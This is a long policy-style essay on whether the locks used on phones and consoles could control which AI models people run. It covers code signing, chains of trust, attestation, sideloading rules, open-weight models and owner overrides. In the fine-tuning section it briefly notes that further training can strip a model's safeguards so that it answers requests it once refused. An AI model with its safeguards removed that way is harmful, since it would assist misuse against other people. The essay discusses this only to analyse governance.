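# Locked-down computers as a precedent for controlling which AI models people can run

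## General-purpose computers, appliances and AI models

A locked-down computer runs only software approved by its maker or by someone the maker has chosen. Most people in rich countries own one. An iPhone runs apps that Apple has approved, and an Xbox plays games that Microsoft has approved, though the chips in both devices could run much more. But anyone with a powerful enough computer can download a capable AI model and run it at home, where the model's developer can't monitor or withdraw it. The methods that keep unapproved games off a console might also be used to keep unapproved AI models off a computer. Whether that would work depends on what the existing locks control and what kind of thing an AI model is.

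### One machine, many jobs

A general-purpose computer can run any program that its memory and speed allow. In 1936, before such machines existed, the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device that read and wrote symbols on a tape by following a fixed table of rules, with a different table for each job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* explains that some tables are complex enough to let a device read the table of any other such device and do whatever that device would have done. A device with such a table is called universal. Turing (1950) pointed out in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that, speed aside, nobody needs to design a new machine for each new kind of computing, because one digital computer can do it all with the right program.

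A laptop works as a spreadsheet while it runs a spreadsheet program, and as a game while it runs a game. The same is true, less obviously, of radios. In *The Coming War on General Computation*, the writer Cory Doctorow (2011) described the modern radio as a general-purpose computer with some software and fast converters that turn signals into numbers and back. With different software, a baby monitor becomes a transmitter for air traffic control. The converters matter because universality covers only computing, and no program can give a laptop an aerial or memory it lacks. Memory is the main limit on which AI models a person can run at home.

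Turing also described how a computer runs a program. A computer has a store that holds numbers, a unit that carries out operations such as adding, and a control that fetches instructions from the store and ensures they are carried out in order. One of Turing's sample instructions adds the number in position 6809 of the store to the number in position 4302 and puts the result back in 4302. The machine might store this instruction as 6809430217, where the last two digits, 17, stand for the operation.

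A program is a list of such instructions, and data are the numbers they work on. Both sit in the same store, and nothing in the digits 6809430217 marks them as an instruction. They are an instruction when the control fetches and executes them, and data when another instruction adds seven to them. The distinction is easier in daily life, where a word processor is a program and a letter is data. But data can closely control what a program does. The formulas in a spreadsheet file are data to the spreadsheet program, yet they determine what the computer calculates.

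An appliance here means a general-purpose computer set up to run only what its maker or another authority permits. A pocket calculator is not an appliance in this sense, because its circuits can do little besides calculate. The iPhone and the Xbox are appliances, and Doctorow's complaint is that such a device is a complete computer with restrictions added. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain also cites both, calling them "tethered appliances" because only the vendor and its selected partners can easily modify them, and the vendor can keep doing so over the network after the sale. The lock usually relies on code signing, a cryptographic way for the device to check who approved a program.

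### A file of numbers and a program that reads it

The models behind chatbots are neural networks, which pass information through layers of simple connected units that loosely imitate brain cells. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, developers feed the network enormous quantities of examples, and when it makes mistakes an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does better. Nobody writes the weights by hand. When training stops, the developer can save them to disk as a data file, usually a very large one.

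To get an answer from the file, someone has to run an inference program, which loads the weights and uses them to produce output. For a language model, the program splits the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns these into numbers. It then does a series of multiplications and additions with the weights, layer by layer, until it has a score for every token that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

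An inference program can be short. According to SourceForge's *llama2.c* page, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote one for Meta's Llama 2 models in 700 lines of the language C, and the program's practical limit is models of around 7 billion weights. The program uses an uncompressed format with 32 bits per weight, so a model of that size takes up about 28 gigabytes. A patient reader could get through the program in an afternoon, but the printed weights would fill a library, and no one could understand them by reading them.

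A more recent case is *ds4.c*, an inference program from May 2026 by the programmer antirez. It runs DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model with 284 billion weights, on high-end Apple computers. The user fetches the weights with a small script, compiles the program and types a question. In building it, antirez had strong assistance from OpenAI's GPT 5.5 and drew heavily on two earlier public projects, llama.cpp and GGML. One skilled person can therefore write such a program with the help of an AI assistant and other people's published code.

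A list of approved programs would also not settle which models people can run, because a program can often run more than one model. The first version of ds4.c could read only the DeepSeek files that antirez had prepared for it. By September 2026, according to a copy of the project's description on the site CodeKK, it supported a larger DeepSeek model, several GLM models from the developer Z.AI and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The same model can also run on different programs. DeepSeek runs V4 Flash on its own software, and antirez checks ds4.c by comparing its output with that of DeepSeek's official service.

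In Turing's terms, the inference program is the list of instructions and the weights are numbers in the store. An operating system treats a file of weights much as it treats a video, but that file contains nearly everything that makes one model more capable or more dangerous than another. Console makers developed their locks for programs, whereas the part of an AI model worth locking is the weights, which are data.

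### Training, running and altering a model

Training a model takes far more resources than running it. The first and most computationally intensive stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Running a finished model, known as inference, may need only one machine. On a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory, antirez measured DeepSeek V4 Flash producing about 27 tokens a second after a short prompt, which is faster than most people read. That is a single measurement on an expensive laptop, and the largest downloadable models still need far more hardware. Even so, a restriction that works on the few organisations able to train such a model may have no effect on the many people able to run it.

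Both jobs rely mainly on graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed these chips to draw the pictures in games, which requires doing the same simple calculation on many numbers at once, and neural networks need much the same thing. Consumer graphics chips go into gaming PCs, consoles and laptops, usually one to a machine. Data-centre AI chips have more and faster memory, and fast links that let thousands of them work on a single model. Their makers sell them mostly to companies that run them in bulk. These differences are decisive for training a leading model but matter less for running one. Apple's recent computers let the graphics processor use the machine's main memory, which is why a laptop can hold a model of this size. In a blog post, antirez also names the DGX Spark, a small desktop machine from Nvidia, as suitable hardware.

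Quantization, which means storing a model's weights with fewer bits, makes it possible to run a model of 284 billion weights on a laptop. At 16 bits each, a common format, the weights would take up 568 gigabytes. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 2-bit number only four, so going from 16 bits to 2 rounds the weights drastically, and the skill lies in choosing which ones to round. In the smallest version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, antirez compressed only the model's "experts", blocks of weights that make up most of the file. The model uses just a few experts for any one token.

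Pinokio's *[Research] ds4 Models and System Requirements*, an installation guide, gives the resulting sizes as 86.7 gigabytes for the 2-bit version, meant for Macs with 128 gigabytes of memory, and 165 gigabytes for the 4-bit version, meant for machines with 256 or more. antirez gives 81 gigabytes for the smaller file, probably because he is using binary gigabytes, since 86.7 billion bytes come to about 81 of them. Turing put the capacity of the Manchester computer of 1950 at about 165,000 bits, so holding the smaller file would take about four million of those machines.

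Fine-tuning is further training that alters the weights of a finished model, typically on a much smaller and more specific set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. The safety report mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated with stronger models. The same technique can remove a developer's safeguards, so that a model trained to refuse certain requests starts to answer them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that ordinary, harmless training data can also weaken safeguards by accident.

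Quantization and fine-tuning both produce a new file, which makes it hard to define what counts as "the same model". A quantized copy may behave almost identically to the original even though most of its stored numbers differ, while a fine-tuned copy can behave very differently in important respects after only small changes to its numbers. Any lock meant to recognise a model has to handle both cases.

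### Downloaded models and hosted models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for the Chinese organisation Concordia AI together with Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models. They distinguish open-weight models from fully "open source" ones because most developers who release weights withhold the training data and training software. The weights of a hosted model stay on its provider's servers. The customer sends text over the network, and the provider runs the model and sends back the output.

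The provider of a hosted model keeps several kinds of control that are separate from the weights. Customers use the model through a larger system, which can include a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers. ChatGPT, for instance, combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat window, web access and content processing. The provider can also look for patterns of abuse, close an account or withdraw the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the weights and decides whether to add a filter, and the developer cannot see how the model is then used. Tse and colleagues observe that a company can always release the weights of a hosted model later, but cannot close an open-weight model once people have copied it.

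This matters more because open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the most capable open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (August 2026). If that gap holds, downloadable models will be able to do what only hosted models can do in that field today within a year, though they may at first be too big to run on a laptop.

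### What a lock might control

A lock on a computer could restrict which programs run on it, which models run on it, or what people do with those models. The three are easy to confuse because each controls "AI on a device". On the laptop with ds4.c described earlier, a lock on programs would stop ds4.c from starting. A lock on models would let ds4.c start and read one file of weights, such as the original DeepSeek release, but block a fine-tuned copy with the safeguards removed. A lock on use would allow both the program and the file, but would have to distinguish a request to find the weak points in one's own server from a request to find them in somebody else's, and the two requests could be worded identically.

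The last of these problems hardly comes up on a games console. A racing game is for racing, so by choosing which programs to approve, the manufacturer more or less controls what owners do with them. Approving a general-purpose AI model doesn't give the same control, because people can use the same weights for poetry, tax advice or malicious software. Whoever approves the file approves all of these uses, except where safeguards in the weights or around them hold. In this respect, loading such a model onto an appliance is a little like putting a second general-purpose machine inside the first.

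Providers of hosted models have some control over use because they can see what customers ask. But Tse and colleagues concede that providers have only a limited view of what customers finally do with the output. When people run an open-weight model on their own computer, no provider can see how they use it unless someone builds monitoring into the device.

Phones and consoles are good evidence that a manufacturer can control which programs run on a general-purpose computer after selling it. How much does that show about controlling which AI models run, or what people use them for?

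## How a maker locks a computer

Code signing relies on a pair of numbers called keys. The maker keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign programs. The maker puts the public key in every device, which uses it to check those signatures. The public key can't produce signatures, so an owner who reads it out of a phone still can't use it to approve an app.

### A signature worked through

The signer first runs the whole program file through a hash function, a standard procedure that produces a number of fixed length called a digest. Changing even one bit of the file almost always gives a different digest. Suppose the digest is 65. In RSA, a widely used signature scheme, the signer has a modulus, a public exponent and a private exponent. In this toy example, the modulus is 3233, the public exponent is 17 and the private exponent is 2753. To sign the program, the signer raises 65 to the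 power 2753, divides the result by 3233 and keeps the remainder, 588, as the signature. The signer then distributes the signature with the program.

A device that receives the program calculates the digest itself. It then raises 588 to the power 17, divides by 3233 and compares the remainder with the digest. It can take the remainder after each multiplication, so it never has to handle the full number 588^17. Squaring 588 leaves a remainder of 3046, squaring that leaves 2639, and two more squarings leave 439 and then 1974, which is the remainder for 588^16. Multiplying 1974 by 588 leaves 65. So 588^17 mod 3233 = 65, where "mod" means the remainder after division. This matches the digest, so the program passes.

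If someone alters the program so that its digest is 66, the signature still yields 65, so the check fails. The right signature for 66 is 2215, but calculating it requires the private exponent.

In the toy example, an attacker can easily factor the modulus 3233 into 61 times 53, then use the factors to calculate the private exponent 2753 from the public exponent 17. Real RSA keys typically have a modulus of at least 2,048 bits, which is over 600 decimal digits, and there is no publicly known practical way to factor a properly made one. Real digests are also longer, commonly 256 bits. With only a few thousand possible digests, an attacker could make meaningless changes to a malicious program until its digest came out as 65. With a 256-bit digest, the expected number of attempts has 78 digits. Real systems also pad the digest in a fixed format before signing it, and many use elliptic curves,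 a different branch of mathematics, instead of RSA, but they all use one key to sign and another to check the signature.

### From the chip to the app

The check is worth little if someone can replace the public key or the software that does the checking. According to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*, the first code that an iPhone's main processor runs comes from the Boot ROM, memory that can't be changed after the chip is made. The Boot ROM also holds Apple's public key. Nobody can replace the key by rewriting this memory, but Apple can't fix mistakes in it either, which has helped some owners break the lock.

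The Boot ROM code uses the key to check iBoot, the program that loads the operating system, and runs it only if Apple has signed it. iBoot then checks the kernel, the part of the operating system that controls everything that runs afterwards. In this sequence, called a chain of trust, each piece of software checks the signature of the next before running it. If iBoot fails to load or fails its check, the phone stops in a recovery mode and the owner has to connect it to a computer and restore it to factory settings. The phone's cellular radio and its Secure Enclave, a separate processor that protects encryption keys, check their own software in much the same way.

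Only the first link has to be permanent. Apple can replace iBoot and the kernel whenever it likes, as long as it signs the new versions. The course notes in MIT's *Case Study* (2023) give two reasons Apple would want this arrangement: to stop attackers from installing an operating system with a back door, and to stop owners from installing one of their own choosing, which would free them from Apple's restrictions on apps. The handwritten notes for MIT's *Lecture 18* (2022) list avoiding Apple's share of app sales among an owner's possible reasons for replacing the system.

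Once the kernel is running, it extends the chain to apps. Apple requires all executable code on the phone to be signed with a certificate that Apple has issued, as Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS* explains. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular developer. The phone can check Apple's signature on the certificate, then use the key in the certificate to check the app, so it doesn't need a list of every developer.

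Apple verifies a developer's identity before issuing a certificate, and reviews each app before it goes into the App Store. A business can write apps for its own staff without going through the store, but a phone must get Apple's confirmation before running one for the first time. The result is an allowlist, a list of the only apps allowed to run, although most of it exists as signatures attached to apps rather than as a list stored on the phone.

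The signature also covers what an app may do. Each app runs in a "sandbox", where it can't access other apps' files. An app that needs more access must have an entitlement, which is a permission written into the signed file. For example, Apple must approve an app's access to health data during review. According to Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*, a developer can't add an entitlement to a signed app without invalidating its signature.

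### While the program runs

Something could alter an app after the phone first checks it, so an iPhone also checks code as it loads from storage into memory, one page (a small block of fixed size) at a time. Apple's *Intro to app security for iOS and iPadOS* describes this as a check that nobody has modified the app since it was installed or last updated. The signature covers a list of digests, one per page, so the phone can check a page without rereading the whole app.

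An app that writes new instructions for itself is a harder problem. Instructions in a phone's memory are only numbers, as they were in Turing's store. An app that had passed Apple's review could download code that looked like an ordinary file, put it in memory and have the processor execute it, without any reviewer having seen it.

Apple prevents this by controlling how apps can use memory. The processor can mark a page of memory as non-executable, and an ordinary app can't have a page that is both writable and executable. So the app can write any numbers to memory, but it can't run them as instructions. In effect, the phone separates program from data, which Turing's design did not.

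Apple makes an exception for its own browser, Safari. Web pages contain JavaScript programs, which Safari runs faster by translating them into the processor's own instructions. To do this, it has to write new code and then execute it. The kernel allows this only for an app with an entitlement that Apple keeps for itself. The app can request memory for this code only once, and the kernel places that memory at a random address.

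The ban covers only instructions for the processor, which leaves a large gap. An app can contain an interpreter, a program that reads a file and carries out what it describes. The phone checks the interpreter's code but treats the file as data, as it would a file of model weights.

All of this depends on the kernel working as Apple intended, and kernels have bugs. On newer iPhones, Apple moved part of the enforcement into separate components, one with more privileges than the kernel, so that control over what runs is supposed to hold even if an attacker can write to the kernel's memory. Apple's *Operating system integrity* lists the same components on the Mac but without the signed-code rule, "because macOS is designed to run any code". Apple puts chips from the same M series into Macs and iPads, so on these machines the difference in what owners can run is Apple's choice rather than a hardware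 limit.

### Control after the sale

A signature does not expire on its own. If Apple signed a version of its operating system three years ago, the signature is still mathematically valid today, even if researchers have since found a serious flaw in that version. A thief or a spy might want to reinstall the old version to use the flaw, and an owner might want to reinstall it because the new one is slow.

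Apple approves each installation separately, as its *Secure software updates* describes. The request to Apple's server contains digests of each part of the new system, the phone's unique chip number and a random number called a nonce. The server compares the digests with those of the versions that Apple currently allows. If they match, it adds the chip number and signs the result, and the phone checks this approval every time it starts up. The chip number makes the approval useless on any other phone, and the nonce stops anyone from saving the server's answer and reusing it. When Apple wants to retire a version, it stops signing new approvals for it. Because every update needs a new approval, nobody can update an iPhone without a connection to Apple.

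Revocation means withdrawing an approval the maker has given. On the Mac, for example, developers who sell outside Apple's store send their programs to Apple for notarization, a scan for known malware. If Apple finds none, it issues a "ticket" that the developer attaches to the program. If malware turns up later, Apple may revoke the developer's certificate and issue revocation tickets for the files involved, according to Apple's *Protecting against malware in macOS*. Macs fetch these tickets in the background and stop opening the files.

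A revocation ticket is an entry on a blocklist, which forbids only the items on it. Like other blocklist entries, it is usually easy to evade, because it identifies a file by its digest, and changing one bit of the file changes the digest. Apple therefore also distributes broader descriptions of malware, which can match variants that nobody at Apple has seen. A Mac that stays offline won't receive new revocations.

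Remote attestation lets a third party find out what software a device is running, whereas the checks so far involve only the device and its maker. Each chip has its own private key, which never leaves the chip, and the manufacturer certifies the matching public key. As the device starts, the chip records a digest of each piece of software before that software runs. A distant server can then send a nonce, which the chip signs together with the recorded digests and returns. The server checks the signature, uses the nonce to confirm that the report is fresh, and compares the digests with those of software it accepts.

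Attestation lets other people refuse to deal with a device because of the software it runs, but it doesn't stop the owner from running anything. Many banking apps, for example, won't work on phones with altered operating systems. The attestation report covers only what the chip measured, usually the software loaded at start-up, so it may reveal little about what that software does afterwards.

A related technique needs no remote party. According to the MIT notes, the Secure Enclave derives an encryption key partly from the contents of its own operating system. If an attacker changes that system, the key changes too and the owner's data stay unreadable.

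### How tightly different devices are locked

The same methods can lock a computer tightly or loosely, depending mostly on whose signatures it accepts and what happens when a signature is missing. The table shows the situation in late 2026.

| Device | Who signs apps | Can the owner install from elsewhere? | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | Apple, or developers with an Apple certificate | From other app stores in the EU, Japan and Brazil; from websites in the EU | Apple's check of every app, plus permission in the settings |
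| Android phone | Developers, with keys they make themselves | Yes | A growing requirement that developers register with Google, or a one-day wait for the owner |
| Mac | Developers with an Apple certificate | Yes | A warning, which the owner can override in the settings |
| Windows PC | Developers, with certificates from commercial authorities | Yes | Usually a warning that the owner can click past |
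| Games console | The console maker | Generally no | On an Xbox, a separate mode for developers; on most others, no official route |

The iPhone has opened up the most in recent years, under pressure from regulators and courts, but Apple still controls how owners install other app stores and the apps in them. *Apple opens iOS to rival app stores in Brazil* (Stan, 2026) reports that Apple began allowing other stores there with iOS 26.5. In October, an Australian judge ordered changes in Australia too, according to *Apple must open iPhone to alternative app stores in Australia* (Mendes, 2026). To install another store, an owner in Brazil or Japan must follow a link from the store's website and then allow the store in the phone's settings. The phone also shows a page of information about each app before installation, unless the owner has made that store the default.

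The new rules let other companies sell iPhone apps, but Apple still has to approve and sign them. Every app from another store or a website goes through a version of notarization that, unlike the Mac's, includes human review. According to Apple's *About alternative app distribution*, reviewers look for malware, serious fraud and apps that don't work as promised. Apple doesn't apply its usual standards for content and business practices to these apps. MacRumors' *This is How Notarization Will Work for iOS Apps* (2024) reported that Apple would sign the apps itself and that the phone would check them again at installation.

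Under terms in force in the EU since October, Apple also takes 5 per cent of digital sales in apps that people get outside its store (Apple, 2026). A company that wants to run a rival store must meet one of several conditions, such as having a stock-market listing, venture funding or audited accounts.

Outside these regions, an owner has few ways to sideload apps. *How To Sideload Apps On iOS (Even If You're In The US)* (Espósito, 2026) is a guide for people who want to try. One long-standing method is to sign an app with a free Apple account, as a developer would for testing, but the owner has to sign it again when the permission expires after seven days. With a developer membership, which costs 99 dollars a year, the permission lasts longer.

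Android, by contrast, is becoming more restrictive. App developers have always signed their apps, but with keys they generate themselves, so a signature shows that an update comes from whoever made the original app without showing who that is. Under its new developer verification rules, Google wants each app's name and signing key registered to a person or company whose identity it has checked. A full account costs $25 and requires identification. Students and hobbyists can get a free account without showing a government ID, but they can share an app with at most 50 devices, up from an earlier limit of 20.

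The rules took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, and for now they cover seven app stores, including Google's own and Samsung's. Apps that people install directly are not yet affected, according to Google's *Frequently asked questions*. Siddiqui (2026), in *Google's new Android sideloading rules are live*, reported that phones in those countries were already blocking unregistered apps from other sources, but that report relied partly on a Reddit user's account, and Google's guidance is probably the better authority. The worldwide rollout starts in January 2027 with the same seven stores and extends over several months to every source of apps, including direct installation, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*. By Google's count, registered apps already make up more than 99 per cent of installations.

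Owners can still install unregistered apps through what Google calls the "advanced flow". Google's *Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026) describes the steps. The owner turns on developer mode, confirms that nobody is coaching them, restarts the phone, waits a day and then confirms the change with a fingerprint, face or PIN. The phone then accepts unregistered apps for a week or indefinitely, with a warning each time.

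The steps are meant to stop scammers who keep a frightened victim on the phone and talk them through installing a malicious app. Restarting the phone cuts off the call, and the wait gives the victim time to ask someone else. A determined owner has to wait a day only once, and can avoid the wait entirely by installing apps from a computer with ADB, Google's developer tool. Some owners still object. *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) cites a poll in which 82 per cent of respondents called the process overkill or said it made Android less open. The poll ran on a site for Android enthusiasts, so it shows little about what most owners think.

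How Google is introducing the rules may matter more than the rules themselves. Google delivers them through Google Play services, which it updates over the network, to certified phones running Android 7 (released in 2016) or later. It can therefore add a lock to phones that people bought years ago without one, which is what Zittrain meant by "tethered". The exceptions are alternative versions of Android, such as GrapheneOS and LineageOS, whose developers will not adopt the check, according to Siddiqui.

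The Mac gives its owner more control. Its Gatekeeper feature checks that a downloaded program comes from a developer known to Apple, that Apple has notarized it and that nobody has altered it. But the owner can open a program that fails these checks, or turn Gatekeeper off, according to Apple's *Gatekeeper and runtime protection in macOS*. This is an owner override, a design that lets the device's owner lift or redirect the lock. Apple has made the override less convenient over time. BetaNews' *Devs beware* reported that macOS Sequoia, the 2024 version, would remove a shortcut that let people get past Gatekeeper's warning by holding the Control key while clicking.

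Windows is looser still for ordinary programs and will usually run an unsigned one after a warning. Developers buy signing certificates from commercial authorities, and these certificates can cost several hundred dollars a year. Microsoft is much stricter about drivers, which run inside the kernel and control hardware, and normally requires its own signature on them. Some Windows 11 machines also have Smart App Control, which blocks unsigned programs that Microsoft's service can't identify as safe. The owner can't make an exception for one program but can switch the feature off.

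Game consoles are among the most tightly locked computers. The maker signs every game, and the console checks its software from the chip upwards, as the iPhone does. According to the MIT lecture notes, the iPhone's start-up sequence is very similar to that of Sony's PlayStation 3. Microsoft lets Xbox owners register as developers and switch the console into a mode that runs their own programs but not ordinary games. Sony and Nintendo give such access only to developers they have approved, usually on special hardware.

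### What a signature shows

A valid signature shows that someone with a particular private key approved this exact file, and that the file has not changed since. It does not show that the program is safe. In the toy example, the digest 65 could belong to a calculator or to a program that empties bank accounts, and the arithmetic would be the same.

Any assurance of safety has to come from what the signer checked before signing, and this varies widely. Apple's reviewers examine iPhone apps, while notarization on the Mac only scans for malware that Apple already knows about. Google verifies only the developer and says it collects no information about what an app contains or does. It argues that a criminal who must give a real identity will find it harder to come back with another malicious app after Google removes the first.

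Malware has still got through. In 2015 attackers in China circulated an altered copy of Xcode, the Apple program that developers use to build apps. Many Chinese developers downloaded it from local mirrors, which were faster than Apple's site. The altered copy, known as XcodeGhost, inserted malicious code into whatever they built. The developers were honest and signed their apps as usual, and Apple's reviewers let the apps into the store. The signatures were all valid because the malicious code was already in the apps when the developers signed them.

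In 2020 security researchers found that Apple had notarized copies of Shlayer, a common piece of Mac malware, because its scan had missed them. Attackers can also steal a signing key. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010, included Windows drivers signed with the keys of two Taiwanese hardware companies. Windows accepted the drivers as the companies' own work because the signatures were valid.

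Locked devices have other defences against a malicious program with a valid signature. The sandbox stopped the XcodeGhost apps from reading text messages and browsing history, although they could still open fraudulent web pages and read the clipboard, where people often copy passwords. Apple's review didn't catch the malware, but the MIT lecturers thought that having a single store made it easier to clean up afterwards.

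## The argument that an appliance is a whole computer with a lock on it

The locks on phones and consoles sit on hardware that could run other software. Doctorow built a case against such locks on that fact in his talk, which he gave at a hackers' conference in Berlin in December 2011. The case has five steps:

1. Nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except the ones somebody objects to.
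2. An appliance is therefore a complete computer with extra software that overrules its user.
3. That software has to hide from the owner and resist removal, or the owner would delete it.
4. The bans fail anyway, and each failure leads to a stricter ban.
5. The entertainment industry was only the first to ask for such locks, and others with weightier complaints will follow.

He concluded that owners must be able to see what their devices are running and stop it. Some steps in his argument are engineering claims and others are political forecasts, so different evidence applies to each kind.

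### Wheels, cars and spreadsheets

Doctorow blamed bad technology laws on a rule of thumb that fails for computers, not on stupidity. Lawmakers rely on such rules, he said, to pass decent laws on many subjects they know little about. Under this one, they leave simple, general tools alone and treat a complicated product as a bundle of features, any of which they can order removed. Bank robbers escape on wheels, for example, but no parliament would regulate wheels to prevent robbery, because nobody can make a wheel that works for everyone except robbers. A parliament would at least consider banning hands-free phones in cars. People might dispute the evidence for a ban, but the car would still work as a car without the phone.

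A computer has no spreadsheet part to remove. Its processor runs spreadsheets by adding, comparing and copying numbers, and it needs the same operations for games and letters. A computer that can't run spreadsheets still sounds like a modest request, because a computer is complicated, like a car, and the spreadsheet seems to be one of its features.

The argument is right about the processor but less convincing about the product people buy. An iPhone that won't run one particular game is still a good phone, just as a car with its phone removed is still a car. Whether a restriction is more like removing the car's phone or redesigning the wheel depends on what someone wants to exclude.

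### Named programs and kinds of behaviour

A device can fairly easily block every program that isn't on an allowlist, because it only has to check a signature. Doctorow therefore went too far in *The internet was made for privacy*, a 2025 post on his blog Pluralistic, when he denied that anyone can make a computer that runs only what its manufacturer has authorised. An iPhone that nobody has tampered with is such a computer. His claim is true only in the sense that the chip inside could still run any program if someone got past the lock.

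It is much harder to exclude a kind of behaviour, such as "anything that copies films", while allowing everything else. The obstacle is Rice's theorem, which the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It covers any property that some programs have and others lack, provided the property concerns what programs do rather than how they are written. No procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has such a property.

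Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program would ever erase the disk. For any program P, one could write a program Q that runs P in a sealed-off simulation, where P can't touch the real disk, and then erases the real disk if P finishes. Q erases the disk exactly when P finishes, so running the checker on Q would show whether P finishes or goes on for ever. It follows from Turing's work of 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the checker can't exist. The same argument rules out a checker for copying films or anything else a program might do.

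The theorem assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle someone could trace them all. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states (a number with 2,467 digits), which is too many to trace in practice.

Engineers have two ways round the theorem, and locked devices use both. One is to have a checker reject any program it can't verify. Linux does this with small programs that users load into its kernel, so it rejects some harmless ones. The other is to let the program run and stop it when it tries something forbidden, as a phone's sandbox does when an app tries to open another app's files. This doesn't require predicting what the program will do, but the system has to recognise the forbidden act as it happens. That is easy when the act is opening a file, but harder when it is copying a film, which may look like copying any other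 file.

An allowlist avoids the problem by blocking nearly every program, including any useful one that nobody has submitted for approval. Even then, an approved interpreter can run programs that nobody has reviewed.

AI models raise a similar difficulty. Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to a model with a fixed limit on the length of its text, because such a model always finishes, and somebody could in principle try every prompt. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 prompts of just 100 tokens, so testers can only try a sample. A computer can exactly enforce a ban on running a particular file, but not a ban on running any model that would help with a cyberattack.

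### Software that overrules the owner

Doctorow called the extra software in an appliance spyware, and his best example is Sony. In 2005 it was selling audio CDs, about 6 million by his count, that secretly installed a program on customers' PCs. The program watched for other software trying to read the songs and shut it down. It also altered the operating system to hide itself from lists of files and running programs. Malware writers soon used the same concealment for their own files. In *The coming civil war over general purpose computing*, Doctorow (2012) objected more generally that anyone who hijacks a facility for overruling the owner can use it without the owner finding out.

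Doctorow also argued that copy protection lasts only as long as its workings stay secret. He had a point about films and music, because a film player has to contain the key that decrypts the film, and a skilled owner can extract that key and publish it. The argument fits phones less well. Apple publishes long accounts of how its lock works, and the phone needs only a public key to check signatures, so people who break phone locks generally do it by finding a bug. Remote attestation is closer to the film player, because the chip holds a private key that the owner must never learn.

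Doctorow was right that a lock must resist removal if its purpose is to control the owner, but it doesn't have to be hidden. He mentioned Nintendo's 3DS, a handheld console released in 2011, which he said checked for altered system software and disabled itself if it found any.

### A lock the owner can lift

Doctorow did not object to the technology itself. In the 2012 talk he described two ways to set up a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in most PCs. Under what he called "lockdown", the chip comes with a list of trusted keys, and the computer starts only software signed by the holders of those keys. Under "certainty", the owner picks the keys, and the chip reports who signed each piece of start-up software. Both use the same cryptography, but certainty lets the owner detect a tampered operating system and still choose which one to run.

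The phrase "owner override" comes from an earlier and narrower proposal. In the early 2000s, Microsoft and an industry consortium were planning new security hardware for PCs under the name trusted computing. Seth Schoen (2003) reviewed the plans in *Trusted Computing* for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group. He saw benefits in keeping programs out of each other's memory and in storage that only the right program on the right machine could decrypt, but he objected mainly to remote attestation.

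At the time, some banks' websites required Microsoft's browser, and customers got around this by setting other browsers to identify themselves as Microsoft's. Attestation would have prevented this. A bank, or a software company that wanted to shut out rivals, could have demanded a signed report of what software a computer was running and refused service to anyone running software it didn't approve of. The computer's owner could have declined to send the report, but would then have lost the service.

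In *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, Schoen proposed that an owner sitting at the machine should be able to have the chip sign a false report, attesting to values the owner had chosen instead of the digests it had recorded. A virus couldn't do this, because the override would require the owner's physical presence. The bank would still learn about changes made without the owner's knowledge, but not about deliberate ones. Schoen wrote that the consortium's members had so far resisted the idea.

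Princeton CITP's blog post *Fixing Trusted Computing* welcomed the proposal and judged that it would preserve most of the security benefits. Others thought it destroyed the point of attestation. An unsigned reply, Unlimited Freedom's *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003), compared it to fixing the limitations of cryptographic certificates by letting anyone forge them. In *Owner Override* (2003), the legal scholar Stefan Bechtold objected more precisely that the override would defeat every service that has to guard against malicious users, not just the copy protection that EFF disliked.

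Bechtold suggested keeping the reports truthful and restricting by law what companies could do with them. Under such a law, AOL could refuse to connect an insecure messaging program, but it couldn't refuse Yahoo's if that was as secure as AOL's own. He admitted that a company might easily present a commercial motive as a security concern.

Schoen and his critics largely agreed that a PC with an override "can no longer be expected to enforce policies against its owner", as Schoen put it, but they disagreed about whether this was a fault. Schoen himself counted cheating in online games among the drawbacks. A lock that the owner can lift protects well against thieves and viruses, but it cannot restrain the owner, who is usually the person a government would want to stop from running certain AI models at home.

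However, a computer's owner and its user may be different people. Schoen pointed out that a company could still control its employees' PCs because the company would hold the override. Doctorow thought that if his side won, the hardest remaining question would be how much say users should have over computers they don't own, and he had no general answer. Similarly, an employer or a school could keep unapproved AI models off its own machines without any lock that restricts owners.

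*Stopping the Future of the Internet* (Zittrain, 2008) proposed splitting a PC into two virtual machines, which are software imitations of separate computers. The "Green" one would hold tax returns and reliable programs. The "Red" one would run anything and have a reset button to return it to a safe state if an experiment went wrong. The owner would get most of the safety of an appliance and still be able to try programs written by strangers.

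He acknowledged several drawbacks. People would want to move files from Red to Green, and a virus might come with them. Somebody would still have to decide which software was safe enough for Green, and an owner who could judge that well would have less need for the division. Worst of all, an infected Red machine could still send spam or attack other computers. The division protects the owner's files but does little to protect anyone else, so a dangerous AI model running on the Red side would be just as dangerous to other people as one on an undivided computer.

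### From one ban to the next

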